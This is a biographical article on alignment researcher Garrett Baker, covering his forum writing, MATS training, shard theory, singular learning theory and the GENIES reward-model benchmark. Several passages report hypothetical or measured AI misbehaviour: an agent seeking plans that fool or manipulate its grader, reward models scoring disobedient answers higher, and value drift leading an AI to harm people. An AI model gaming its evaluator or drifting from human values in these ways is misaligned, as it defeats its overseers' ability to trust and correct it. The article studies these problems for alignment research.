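# Garrett Baker: career from LessWrong user D0TheMath to Timaeus researcher

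## Forum beginnings, first training programme and the ideas behind the later work

Garrett Baker researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Baker started by writing on internet forums as D0TheMath, then trained twice in the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors for some months. Baker worked independently between the two rounds of training. Baker then joined Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in October 2023 that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, and has co-authored papers there on the internal structure of language models.

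### The account and the early record

Much of Baker's early work appeared on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a public forum for essays on reasoning, and it increasingly covers AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site for technical alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The D0TheMath account now shows the name Garrett Baker on both sites, and Baker's résumé links to a LessWrong account whose address still contains the old handle. It is unclear when or why the display name changed.

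Baker's earliest post with a known date appears to be a LessWrong question, "Information on time-complexity prior?", from 8 January 2021. A prior is the probability a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing evidence, and a time-complexity prior would favour hypotheses that a computer can run in fewer steps. The question received two comments.

In an undated self-introduction, Baker described studying mathematics as an undergraduate at the University of Maryland, College Park, and starting a group there for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Baker had finished the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, at the end of ninth grade, then began following effective altruism and switched career plans to alignment.

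Baker's first public project was a podcast. In June 2021 Baker commented on *Reading the EA Forum; audio content*, in which David Reinstein, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, asked for volunteers to record posts from the Effective Altruism Forum. On 5 July D0TheMath (2021) announced the podcast in *The EA Forum Podcast is up and running*, with three recordings ready, and asked for more narrators. Baker read some episodes, including an essay on the eradication of smallpox, and edited other volunteers' readings, according to the credits of Baker's *Effective Altruism Forum Podcast* (2021). The narrations ran until January 2022. The EA Forum Team later launched an official version and, in *Announcing: EA Forum Podcast*, thanked Garrett Baker and David Reinstein for the volunteer one, which gives some outside confirmation that D0TheMath was Baker.

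### Summer 2022 with John Wentworth

In an undated résumé, Baker lists a placement with John Wentworth from June to September 2022, in the training programme then called SERI MATS. Wentworth is an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong and is best known for work on abstraction, which is roughly how a mind can think about a tree without tracking every leaf.

In an Alignment Forum comment, Baker explained that Wentworth does not look for easy problems to work on. Wentworth had worked on values because solving that problem would also solve corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. By the same reasoning, solving abstraction would also solve values, corrigibility and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network).

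A MATS placement is more like an apprenticeship than a course. The best available description is of the cohort of Jesse Hoogland, who later co-founded Timaeus. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, participants spent six weeks online and then two months together in Berkeley. They ran their own study groups, on linear algebra among other things, gave short weekly talks and attended workshops on research tools and technical writing. A support team, new that year, coached them through research difficulties. Baker's dates would fit a schedule of about that length, but it is unclear whether Baker was in Hoogland's cohort or had the same coaching.

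In *D0TheMath's Shortform*, a running page of brief posts, Baker later discussed another researcher's view that people become great at research only through long periods of work with plenty of feedback from a mentor. If that is right, Baker wrote, MATS should probably train people for two to six years instead of two to six months.

Baker spent October 2022 to January 2024 as an independent researcher, then returned to MATS under Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, whom MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* lists as Timaeus's executive director and director of research respectively. Baker did much of the learning in these years alone, and claimed on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects, to be self-taught in machine learning, convex optimisation and probability theory. The résumé's education section supports this, listing about a dozen textbooks and three online courses. It has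 no entry for a university, so the length of the Maryland period is unknown.

Baker kept posting on LessWrong after moving into professional research. Between November 2025 and March 2026, Baker posted eighteen announcements for the Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group, which met on Tuesdays at the Lighthaven conference venue in Berkeley. Baker also published two short essays on mathematics and theory in science, "The reasonable effectiveness of mathematics" in November 2025 and "Why the alchemists couldn't build rockets" in December. The first title plays on a 1960 article by the physicist Eugene Wigner, who called the usefulness of mathematics in natural science unreasonable. Baker had touched on a similar puzzle before, in a Shortform note on why linear algebra turns up everywhere in applied work. Baker liked the mathematician Lloyd Trefethen's answer, which is that real systems are nonlinear,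 but people end up with linear algebra because they approximate those systems with linear ones to make them manageable and then break them into discrete pieces to fit them on a computer.

Nearly all of this biography comes from Baker. The résumé and forum profiles are self-descriptions, several of them undated, and the résumé ends before Timaeus, so it does not show when Baker joined. Outside records are sparser. Longterm Wiki's grant entry, *MATS 3-month stipend to use singular learning theory*, lists Baker as the recipient and the Long-Term Future Fund as the donor. The grant was for research on how machine learning systems come to have the values they do. *Garrett Baker*, a page in an automated bibliography of computer scientists, lists four papers from 2023 to 2026. The papers are the strongest evidence of the research itself, although a co-authored paper rarely shows who did which part.

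### Shard theory

Baker's early alignment writing drew on shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed on LessWrong in 2022. The theory holds that values, in people and in trained networks, consist of many learned influences on decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active only in certain contexts. Someone who passes a bakery may feel drawn to bread because bread has been pleasant before. The same person, out walking with a friend who is short of money, may feel drawn to saving. A person's behaviour depends on which shards the situation activates and how strong those shards are.

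The rival picture treats an agent as having one overall goal and choosing whatever serves it best. The difference matters for reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers train an agent by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The single-goal picture raises the worry that the agent will come to want reward itself. Shard theorists expect reward to strengthen whatever internal computations produced the rewarded action, in the circumstances where it happened. If they are right, a developer would want to know which shards a given course of training creates and how those shards will behave in situations the training never covered.

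Shard theory is hard to test when stated this loosely, because almost any behaviour can be attributed to some shard. On the Shortform page, Baker proposed a way to test it. A researcher would take a toy network in a very simple environment, list the if-then rules it might learn, and estimate how readily training would favour each one. The researcher would then use shard-style reasoning to predict which rules would prevail and how much weight each would have, train a real network, and check the predictions in new situations.

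Shard theory also shaped Baker's opinion of interpretability. On the Alignment Forum, Baker argued that the field as a whole "seems net-bad". Baker's reasoning was that any advance in understanding networks can help people align them or make them more powerful, and that advances tend to make them more powerful first because alignment is harder and fewer people work on it. Baker advised studying the values of models specifically. The only new alignment method Baker knew to have come from interpretability was activation additions, a technique from shard theorists for steering a model by adding numbers to its internal activity as it runs. A commenter objected that it is unfair to fault interpretability researchers for not producing new alignment methods, since most are not trying to fix a particular problem in present models. Baker granted that targeted research could still be exploratory and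 ambitious, but continued to doubt that the benefits of untargeted work would outweigh the help it gave to people building stronger systems. One example is weak evidence for a judgment about a whole field, but the preference for studying values carried over into Baker's next interest.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of learning by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It deals with models, neural networks among them, in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.)

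For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, and predicts y as a × b × x. If the correct slope is 6, any a and b whose product is 6 give perfect predictions, such as 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 12 and ½. These perfect settings form a curve instead of a single point. Real networks have far more of this redundancy. Swapping two units in the same layer along with all their connections, for instance, doesn't change the output.

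Classical statistics usually assumes that a model has one best setting of its weights, at the bottom of a bowl whose height is the loss, a measure of the model's error that training tries to reduce. Under that assumption, the number of weights determines the model's complexity. That count is misleading for the toy model, which has two weights but only one quantity that matters, the slope.

SLT has a better measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), which captures the effective complexity of a trained model from the geometry of the loss around its weights. Consider all the settings near a trained solution, and ask what share of them have a loss that exceeds the solution's own by less than some small amount ε. As ε gets smaller, so does the share, and the LLC is the number that governs how fast:

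share of nearby settings with excess loss below ε ≈ constant × ε^LLC

A model with a single weight, w, illustrates this. Let the loss be w², which has its minimum at w = 0, and count every w between −1 and 1 as nearby. The excess loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This range makes up a fraction √ε, or ε to the power ½, of the nearby values, so the LLC is ½. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the fraction is the fourth root of ε, and the LLC is ¼. When ε is 0.0001, 1% of the nearby values have an excess loss below ε in the first case and 10% in the second. The w⁴ curve is flatter around its minimum and has the lower LLC, so its minimum is the simpler solution under SLT.

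Flatness can be understood as simplicity because the flatter the region, the less precisely a weight has to be written down for the model to keep working, and less precision takes less information. Narrowing the weight to 1% of the possibilities takes about 6.6 bits, while narrowing it to 10% takes about 3.3.

The LLC of an ordinary bowl with d weights is d/2, so the classical count is a special case. The two-weight slope model has an LLC of ½ at a = 2 and b = 3, whereas a two-weight bowl would have an LLC of 1.

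Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers estimate the LLC by starting from the trained weights, moving them around nearby in small noisy steps, and recording how much the loss rises on average. Baker wondered on the Shortform page whether one could do this one layer at a time, with the rest of the network frozen, and whether the layers' values would add up to the value for the whole network. The slope model shows why they might not. Varying b alone gives an LLC of ½, and so does varying a alone, for a total of 1. Varying both together gives only ½, because a change in one weight can make up for a change in the other.

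The LLC also helps to explain why learning might happen in stages. Watanabe showed that, given n training examples, an ideal learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + LLC × log n

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.1 and an LLC of 1, while another has zero loss and an LLC of 5. With 100 examples and natural logarithms, the totals are about 14.6 and 23.0, so the simpler but less accurate region is preferred. With 1,000 examples, they are about 107 and 35, so the more accurate region is preferred. SLT researchers call such regions phases and the switch between them a phase transition. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a LessWrong dialogue, Baker accepted a looser description of a new phase as an obvious difference in the model "from 20,000 feet".

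Watanabe's learner is Bayesian, meaning it weighs every possible setting by its probability given the data, but real networks train by gradient descent, which follows a single path of small steps towards lower loss. A central uncertainty in applying SLT to AI is how well results about Bayesian learning carry over to gradient descent.

### Developmental interpretability

Researchers in developmental interpretability try to understand a network's internal structure by studying how it forms during training, whereas most interpretability research examines a network after training. They save copies of the network throughout training, estimate quantities such as the LLC for each copy, and look for periods when these quantities change sharply. They then try to find out what formed inside the network during those periods. When Timaeus announced its launch, it named developmental interpretability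 and SLT as its two areas of work. Sudden transitions may be only part of how networks learn, though, and an account of how networks generalise to new data would be valuable whether or not they learn in jumps.

The redundancy that made the toy model singular also matters for alignment. In *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Hoogland and Murfet discussed how a model can change internally without changing its outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour alone would miss such a change. Baker was particularly interested in how values form. In a project proposal on the Shortform page, D0TheMath argued that a theory of how values develop, supported by both mathematics and experiments, could let developers design a course of training and be highly confident of the values it would produce. Baker complained that existing work was sparse and nearly always either all theory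 or all experiment.

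## Shard theory posts and the GENIES benchmark, 2022 to 2023

As an independent researcher, Baker wrote about how values might form in AI systems and how they might go wrong. Baker's résumé lists two joint publications from this period. One is an essay with Alex Turner, who co-developed shard theory and whom Baker also lists as a reference. The other is a paper on the GENIES benchmark. Baker also wrote several shorter posts, starting with an attempt to make shard theory more precise.

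### Putting numbers on shard theory

Baker thought shard theory was promising but hard to test, because nobody could quantify its concepts. Baker suggested a remedy in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, which LessWrong's *shard theory* tag page dates to 21 October 2022. The post treats shards as bidders, each with a number of bids to spend on the actions it favours. That number depends on the agent's surroundings.

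Baker's example is an agent that moves between rooms and has two shards, one that wants doughnuts and one that wants thinness. They have these bids:

| What the agent perceives | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| A doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| A doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| A mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

Several of these conditions can hold at once, and Baker considered two ways of combining their bids. Suppose there is a doughnut in the room and another next door. Adding the bids gives the doughnut shard 10 + 5 = 15 and the thinness shard 1 + 1 = 2. Multiplying them gives the doughnut shard 10 × 5 = 50 and the thinness shard 1 × 1 = 1.

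Without a mirror in the room, the doughnut shard wins easily whether the bids are added or multiplied. With a mirror, adding gives 16 bids against 12, while multiplying gives 50 against 10. Baker did not give a rule for turning bids into actions, but if a shard with more bids gets its way more often, the agent would often hesitate when bids are added and nearly always eat when they are multiplied.

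Baker left other questions for experiments to answer. A second doughnut in the same room should probably count less than the first, but Baker did not know how much less. Shards might also have access to each other's plans and be able to commit to deals. Baker was sure this happens in humans but thought real RL agents might not be advanced enough for it.

Baker proposed a test in a simple grid where each square could hold a doughnut, a mirror or nothing. The agent would gain 1 point for eating a doughnut and lose 10 several steps later, so the best policy would be to eat none. It would also gain half a point for avoiding a room with a doughnut when it had the choice, to encourage something like the thinness shard. Baker, who admitted to not knowing much about RL, wanted a reward scheme that would reliably produce a chosen set of shards, so that researchers could study how the shards' bids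 combine and change. If the model worked, the next step would be to look for the shards inside the network, for example by changing the rewards and seeing which weights changed.

One commenter did not see what the post accomplished, and asked how anyone could test shard theory and what it predicted about real agents. Baker replied with the example of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. A researcher might propose one shard for going towards the cheese and another for going to the upper right corner, with bids that depend on the distance to the cheese. It would count against this model if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's moves, or if the only function that did so just listed the agent's move in every situation, which would explain nothing.

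The second condition is more useful. With two shards and three bands of distance, the model has only six bids to set, so predicting the agent's moves across thousands of mazes would be impressive. But Baker's test can only refute a particular list of shards, and a defender of shard theory could always propose another. Baker replied "Basically, yes" when the commenter asked whether what prevents people from explaining any behaviour with a shard is that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted in pursuing their ends.

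### The essay with Alex Turner

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Turner and Baker argued against building an AI that chooses whatever scores best by a single standard, even when the standard looks sensible.

Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader, which estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an actor, which searches for the plan with the highest estimate. Any grader makes errors, and a search for the highest estimate favours plans that the grader overrates. This is the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the search covers more plans. If all plans were equally good and the grader's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the grader would overrate the best-looking of 10 plans by about 1.5 points on average, the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2, and the best-looking of a million by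 about 4.9.

Turner and Baker expected much worse than this from a very capable actor, because some plans would fool the grader completely. For example, if the grader simulates a human judge, some plan would probably manipulate the judge into giving it an enormous score, and an actor that cares only about scores has a strong incentive to find that plan.

They illustrated the point with a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. One version of the child values hard work and good behaviour, while the other values doing whatever the mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. The two act alike at first. Then the second child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans higher when they involve spending time near him, so the child studies a little less and hangs around the gym a little more. As the second child gets smarter, it finds more such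 flaws in her ratings, which the first child has no reason to look for.

The argument is compatible with agents that evaluate plans. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is still trying to have fun. The argument is also about what a trained agent is trying to do, so it does not rule out using a grader during training.

One commenter objected that an AI which does not choose the highest-scoring plan would lose to one that does in a fair contest, such as economic competition. Someone, apparently Turner, replied that the opposite is true, because an agent that considers every possible plan has to spend effort protecting its judgement from the plans it finds. It would do better to leave large parts of the search space unexplored, as people do when they consider two or three options.

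The commenter answered that people do work this way and still fall for scams and join cults. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and might come across dangerous ideas just as often. Turner granted that some risk remained but expected a reflective agent to steer away from plans that exploit its reasoning. They disagreed about how large the remaining risk is, and the essay's argument cannot settle that.

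It is unclear how much of the essay Baker wrote. The essay uses "I" throughout, and the tag page lists only Turner as the author of the follow-up, dated 29 November 2022.

### Partial alignment and changing values

Turner and Baker's argument makes shard-based agents look safer than agents that maximise a score. Baker was less hopeful in *Pessimistic Shard Theory*, which starts from the claim that training would give an AI some human-like values almost by default. Baker argued that this might be bad, because an AI could care about people enough to keep them alive but too little to let them flourish. The result could be suffering on a vast scale, which alignment researchers call an s-risk.

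In the comments, Baker imagined a superintelligent AI with three shards, for preventing deaths, making diamonds and gaining power. The AI works out that removing everyone's arms and legs would let it make more diamonds and would make people less likely to die in fights. None of its shards gives it a reason not to. Baker's examples from ordinary life, such as families who send dying parents to hospices, persuaded fewer readers, and Baker agreed that they were "terrible". The argument also depends on the premise that most possible worlds with humans in them are bad, which Baker asserted without much support.

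*Value drift threat models* is about whether an AI's good values would last. Baker supposed that an AI had a thousand shards and that one of them happened to be perfectly aligned with humans. If the AI builds a successor, and the successor builds another, care for humans could disappear because each AI would have a slightly different idea of what it meant. Interest in power and in building tools would survive because these are useful in almost any environment. If care for humans had a 90% chance of surviving each step, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten steps and a 12% chance of surviving twenty.

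Baker also suggested that the shards in charge when an AI designs its successor might differ from those in charge the rest of the time. People do something similar when they leave fun out of their moral philosophy, although they care about it a good deal in daily life. An AI might notice the drift in values and stop it, but Baker pointed out that it might also regard the drift as moral progress. One commenter added that a rapid and permanent change in the environment could be enough to cause this, even without successors. Baker told another commenter that the post was possibly "my most important post to-date".

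The Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence credits a third post, *Collective Identity*, to Baker and the users NicholasKees and ukc10014. They wrote it in connection with AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on alignment projects, and it was online by mid-June 2023. They proposed training an AI to model itself as one part of a larger system that includes its human user, with no separate values of its own. They compared this to a soldier falling on a grenade, an action that may be easier to explain by treating the whole troop as the agent.

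The three authors thought that chat assistants were moving away from a shared identity. Developers train these models on many examples of an assistant refusing a user's request, and a model might learn from them that the assistant has its own preferences and is in conflict with the user. They had no alternative training method to offer, and listed the possibility of a shared identity among their open questions.

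### GENIES

In November 2023, Clymer, Baker and colleagues published *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, which tested how reward models generalise from examples that people can judge to harder tasks, including tasks that nobody can check. Developers use reward models to score a language model's responses so that training can reinforce the good ones. They want reward models to work on the harder tasks too, but can train them only on examples that people can judge.

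Nobody can measure this directly, since there are no reliable answers to compare with. As a stand-in, the researchers trained reward models on one type of instruction and tested them on another where the right answer was known, such as easy maths problems and then hard ones. They built 69 of these pairings, which they called distribution shifts. Some involved a large change in subject, difficulty or format, while others tested for a particular mistake.

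The first group gave encouraging results. The researchers took LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, and trained it to choose the better of two responses to programming problems. It then chose correctly on 84% of US history questions, where guessing would score 50%. They also wanted to separate poor generalisation from a plain lack of ability, so they used two further measures:

elicitation = S ÷ T

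differential elicitation = (S − Z) ÷ T

S is the model's accuracy on the new task, and T is roughly the best accuracy it can reach after training on that task directly. Elicitation in the history test was 87%, which implies that T was about 97%. Z is the accuracy of a simple baseline with no such training, which picks the response that is more probable under the language model. Differential elicitation therefore measures how much the training added.

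The probing tests showed that the good results were misleading. In one set, the instructions included a promise of $100 for disobeying them, and the reward model scored the disobedient responses higher. It also scored accurate answers higher when the instructions called for inaccurate ones, and its scores reflected common human misconceptions. The paper's main finding was that reward models do not learn by default to judge whether a response follows instructions, and instead favour responses that sound like the sort of person who appears in internet text.

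The reward model agreed with the simple baseline on 70% of the test examples but was right on only 66%, so it matched the baseline more often than the correct answer. The researchers found only weak support for the obvious explanation that it had learned to use low surprise as a shortcut. They suggested that training might instead draw on whatever features were common in the model's original training text, but had little evidence for that either. Larger models did better on the first group of tests but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

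The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of the most difficult shifts. The researchers compared seven ways of adapting a model to them. The best method, Mass Mean Shift, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones. It reached an average differential elicitation of 12%, compared with 4% for a standard form of fine-tuning and a rough ceiling of 48%. Its accuracy was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. Baker had been sceptical of interpretability research in general, but methods that read a model's internal activity had a modest advantage on this alignment problem.

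Apart from the age of the models, the results are limited because humans could judge every task, so success might not carry over to tasks beyond human ability. A reward model that does well on average could also still be unsafe to train against, because a language model may learn to exploit the cases the reward model gets wrong. Turner and Baker had described a similar problem a year earlier.

Baker was the second of four authors. The other three, Joshua Clymer, Rohan Subramani and Sam Wang, were at Columbia University. Baker's exact part in the work is unclear. Clymer later returned to the problem of unreliable measurement in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, written with Westover and Khandelwal. They proposed that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment each time using fixed, unreliable tests.

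Baker later wrote that in the months after ChatGPT's release, people openly compared many competing frameworks for explaining what was going on in AI, including shard theory. Baker wrote that those conversations had mostly stopped, or that perhaps Baker no longer heard them because of being "around very different people now" and doing very different work. Baker did not know whether the change was good or bad but sometimes felt nostalgic.

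## The turn to singular learning theory and experiments on game-playing agents, 2023 to 2024

By November 2023, the month the GENIES paper came out, Baker had found a new direction. In the LessWrong post *My hopes for alignment* (2023), Baker explained that using mathematics for alignment had long seemed hopeless. Most attempts at a theory of deep learning had failed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment, seemed likely to take too long. The most successful theory Baker knew of was Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with how an agent should reason about a world bigger than itself. Baker found it insightful but thought it relied on too many assumptions, and nobody had built the kind of agent it describes.

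Baker had at first dismissed SLT for similar reasons. After going to a conference on it in Berkeley, Baker tried some of its methods, got poor results and stopped following the field for a few months. A weekend project by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob changed Baker's mind. They studied a small network that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). The LLC rose when the loss suddenly fell, as it should when a network enters a new phase, and Baker wrote that SLT's predictions had held with "spooky accuracy".

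Baker also cited Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, who found that another toy network went from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss. This happened in ordinary training as well as in the Bayesian learning that SLT describes, which was some evidence that the theory carries over to gradient descent. Both results came from very small networks, though.

### A theorem about two learners

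Baker wanted to turn singular learning theory (SLT) into a theory of alignment by using it to compare two learners, Alice and Bob. Each has an architecture, a source of reward and an environment, and each develops a set of values. Baker hoped to prove a limit on how far Bob's values could differ from Alice's. If Alice were a very ethical human and Bob an AI, developers could then work backwards to find the rewards and environment that would give Bob values like Alice's.

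This would require knowing a lot about how Alice's brain learns. Baker therefore also hoped for whole brain emulation, reproducing a brain in a computer. The more researchers learned about brains, the less they would need from SLT, and vice versa. Baker thought that emulation alone would probably be enough to solve alignment, but that an emulated person might still struggle to become superintelligent without losing their values.

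Kosoy had already described how a theorem about learning could become a guarantee of alignment. Learning theorists often try to limit an agent's regret, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it could have got had it known its environment from the start. For example, an agent that averages 7 points where 10 were possible has a regret of 3. If the reward reflects what people want, proving that regret stays low also proves that the agent does roughly what people want.

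In a LessWrong dialogue published on 1 November 2023, Baker told a user called kave that small errors in an AI's values would compound as the AI modified itself. Baker therefore wanted not only low regret but also an AI that represented its values in the same way as people do. Baker imagined that human brains might naturally form values about how things feel, while a language model might form values about how things look as text. Developers who rewarded the model for making people happy might then get a model that values cheerful-sounding text. Baker did not expect this example to be true, but used it to show why the format of values might matter.

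### Doubts about the plan

kave asked how likely SLT was to explain something useful about brains if it did so for neural networks. Baker put the chance at 80 to 95%, but suggested asking again in six months, because people who are excited about a theory tend to apply it to everything. kave found the number hard to square with the plan, which needed theory and brain research to keep improving each other and so depended on experimental neuroscience. Baker agreed that this was unlikely to go well, though it was at least a technical problem and not a philosophical one. The estimate turned out to cover something much weaker, namely that SLT would make some nontrivial prediction about the brain. It was not Baker's estimate of the chance that the whole plan would work.

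The plan also required a version of SLT for RL, which did not yet exist. Baker argued that one should be possible because similar networks and algorithms succeed at both RL and supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), and it would be strange if they did so for very different reasons. He expected RL agents to move towards lower regret and higher complexity as they trained. This was a reasonable guess, but an RL agent's actions determine what it sees next, which is an important difference from supervised learning, where the examples are fixed.

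A commenter on the original post worried that classical learning theory's bounds on error are usually too loose to be informative. Someone, apparently Baker, replied that SLT might do better because its main results are equations, while the classical results are only upper bounds.

In the post itself, Baker also worried that the theory might stop working once an AI began to reflect on its own values and influence its own training. Baker's answer was to get human-like values into the AI early, keep them there throughout training, and make sure the rest of the system was ready before reflection began, but Baker had no method for doing this.

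### Would the theory make AI more powerful?

Baker's objection to untargeted interpretability research also applies to SLT. In the post, Baker responded by quoting an earlier forum comment that made an exception for research whose only likely use is alignment. A theory of how values form would meet that condition. Elsewhere in the discussion, Baker suggested that researchers doing exploratory work could publish only the results relevant to their target problem.

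A commenter there pointed out a gap in Baker's reasoning. If making AI more powerful is easy because there are many ways to do it, finding one more may not help much, whereas a single workable alignment method could help enormously if alignment is hard because nobody knows any way to do it. The commenter also thought that untargeted research was more likely to help with problems nobody had thought to target.

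kave found a more practical difficulty, which was that Baker would need a general theory of RL before developing a theory of the values RL produces. Baker agreed, and accepted that the work would probably speed up AI progress a little. But Baker expected only a few "true believers" to care about SLT while it was still general, so its effects would depend on what those people chose to do with it. kave replied that many people were eager to make money by applying RL to language models. Baker admitted to not having thought of that but did not think it made much difference. The disagreement was partly about how long industry would ignore the theory, and neither of them had much evidence about that.

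### The second MATS placement and the maze

Baker wrote in the post that Timaeus was mostly doing the right things but did not seem to be looking into RL. Baker planned to learn SLT in more depth, then extend it to RL, and then start on the brain.

Baker received a three-month stipend of $17,500 from the Long-Term Future Fund for the second MATS placement, which began in January 2024 according to Baker's résumé. This was less than half the fund's average grant around that time. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund paid out 141 grants worth $5,363,105 over those eleven months, or about $38,000 each. EA Funds has since closed the fund and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund.

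Baker described the experiments in a funding proposal on Manifund, *Garrett Baker salary to study the development of values of RL agents*. The first experiments used an agent that learns to navigate a maze. Langosco and colleagues had used the same environment to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Baker wanted to watch the agent's values develop during training, and had promised funders a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Baker largely finished the analysis but judged the results too simple to publish on their own.

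One reason was that there was little development to watch. The agent's reward shot up suddenly, and the way it solved the maze changed only subtly during that jump. This made it hard to come up with hypotheses, especially ones that would apply outside the maze.

The software, on the other hand, was too complicated. It was written in two programming languages, and Baker mostly worked through a poorly documented interface that an earlier MATS team had built. The network was larger than the task needed, so it was hard to interpret and slow to train. Baker could not repeat the training often enough to tell whether the few patterns that appeared were typical.

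Baker also admitted to mistakes, such as sticking with methods after the first few attempts had revealed little and taking too long to try another environment. Baker's lesson was to keep everything as simple as possible except for one interesting complication.

### Too many plants

The next environment was Craftax, a survival game that rewards an agent for reaching achievements. Its software was clean and fast, the agent's network was very simple, and big changes in strategy were easy to spot. The one complication was that the game rewards each achievement only the first time the agent reaches it.

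Placing a plant is one of these achievements. An agent first does it by chance and gets a reward. In the episodes that follow, it places many plants, even though only the first one earns a reward. It then gradually cuts back to one, which is the best it can do.

Baker saw this as an example of a more general pattern. When an agent first finds a reward, it suddenly starts repeating the rewarded behaviour in a wider range of situations. That range then narrows as the agent works out which steps led to the reward. In shard theory's terms, a shard is active in too many contexts at first and then becomes more selective. This would matter for alignment because developers who stopped training too early might get an agent that still overdid whatever they had rewarded.

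There is a simpler explanation that Baker's description does not rule out. Suppose an agent has 20 chances to place a plant in each episode and cannot remember whether it has already placed one. All it can do is place a plant with some fixed probability each time:

| Probability at each chance | Chance of earning the reward | Average number of plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 88% | 2 |
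| 30% | 99.9% | 6 |

This agent has to place several plants to be fairly sure of the reward, so training would push it to place too many. Once it learned to remember the first plant, it could stop at one. A lack of memory, rather than an overly broad value, would then explain the same rise and fall. Baker listed the development of memory in Craftax as a possible subject for a paper, and proposed varying the size of the network's memory for it. That might help to separate the two explanations.

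Baker called the results preliminary, and the proposal does not include graphs or the number of training runs. The observation shows that an agent's behaviour can become too general before it becomes precise. It cannot show that the network contains anything like a shard, or that the agent values plants in any meaningful sense. It is also not yet evidence for SLT, since Baker reported no LLC measurements.

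Baker recognised that people might doubt whether such simple agents have values at all. Baker argued that researchers need to understand basic patterns before complicated ones, and that agents in many environments probably go through similar stages when they find new sources of reward. Baker planned to test this in the autumn of 2024 by looking for the same pattern in an environment where agents must plan ahead.

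### The case to funders

The proposal is undated but seems to be from mid-2024. In July 2024 Baker also published a LessWrong post on the subject, "What and Why: Developmental Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning". The aim was to spend a year studying how agents' values develop and extending SLT to RL, with a submission to a conference or workshop about once a season.

Baker argued that every reason to expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe depends on AIs having different values from ours. This is too strong, since people could also cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI that did exactly what they wanted. A more modest version of the argument is more convincing, which is that developers need to know how training affects an AI's values whether they want it to follow instructions, accept correction or share human values.

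Baker chose RL because it is the easiest way to produce systems that seem to have goals, and because it seemed likely to become a bigger part of AI training. That prediction was right, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with large-scale RL to reason before answering. Baker had decided not to study language models directly because they seemed too complex as a starting point for a theory.

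The proposal had three possible budgets for the year:

| | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $60,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Computing | $5,184 | $5,184 | $5,184 |
| Office | – | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| Hardware, conferences and other costs | – | – | $5,000 |
| Income taxes | $10,748 | $29,623 | $39,613 |
| Total | $75,932 | $139,007 | $173,997 |

Only $432 a month was for computing, so nearly all the money would have paid for Baker's time. Baker was willing to work in three-month blocks for $18,983 each, close to the MATS stipend.

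It is unclear whether anyone funded the proposal or whether the Craftax experiments led to a paper. Baker's undated Manifund profile describes a different project, which was to connect SLT with what researchers know about large language models, including which solutions their training tends to favour.

### SLT for reinforcement learning

Other researchers have since done part of what Baker proposed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Baker is not an author, but four of the five authors, including Murfet, are at Timaeus.

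They replaced the loss in Watanabe's formula with regret, which gives approximately

n × regret + LLC × log n

Here n is the number of recorded episodes, and the LLC comes from the geometry of the regret around the agent's weights. They also had to account for the effect of an agent's actions on its data, so they gave each recorded episode a weight. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. For example, if the policy they are evaluating is twice as likely to take the recorded actions as the policy that actually took them, the episode counts double. The calculation needs only the probabilities of the actions, not knowledge of how the environment works.

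The theory predicts that agents will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Elliott and colleagues tested this with an agent looking for cheese in a simple grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition, while the estimated LLC rose.

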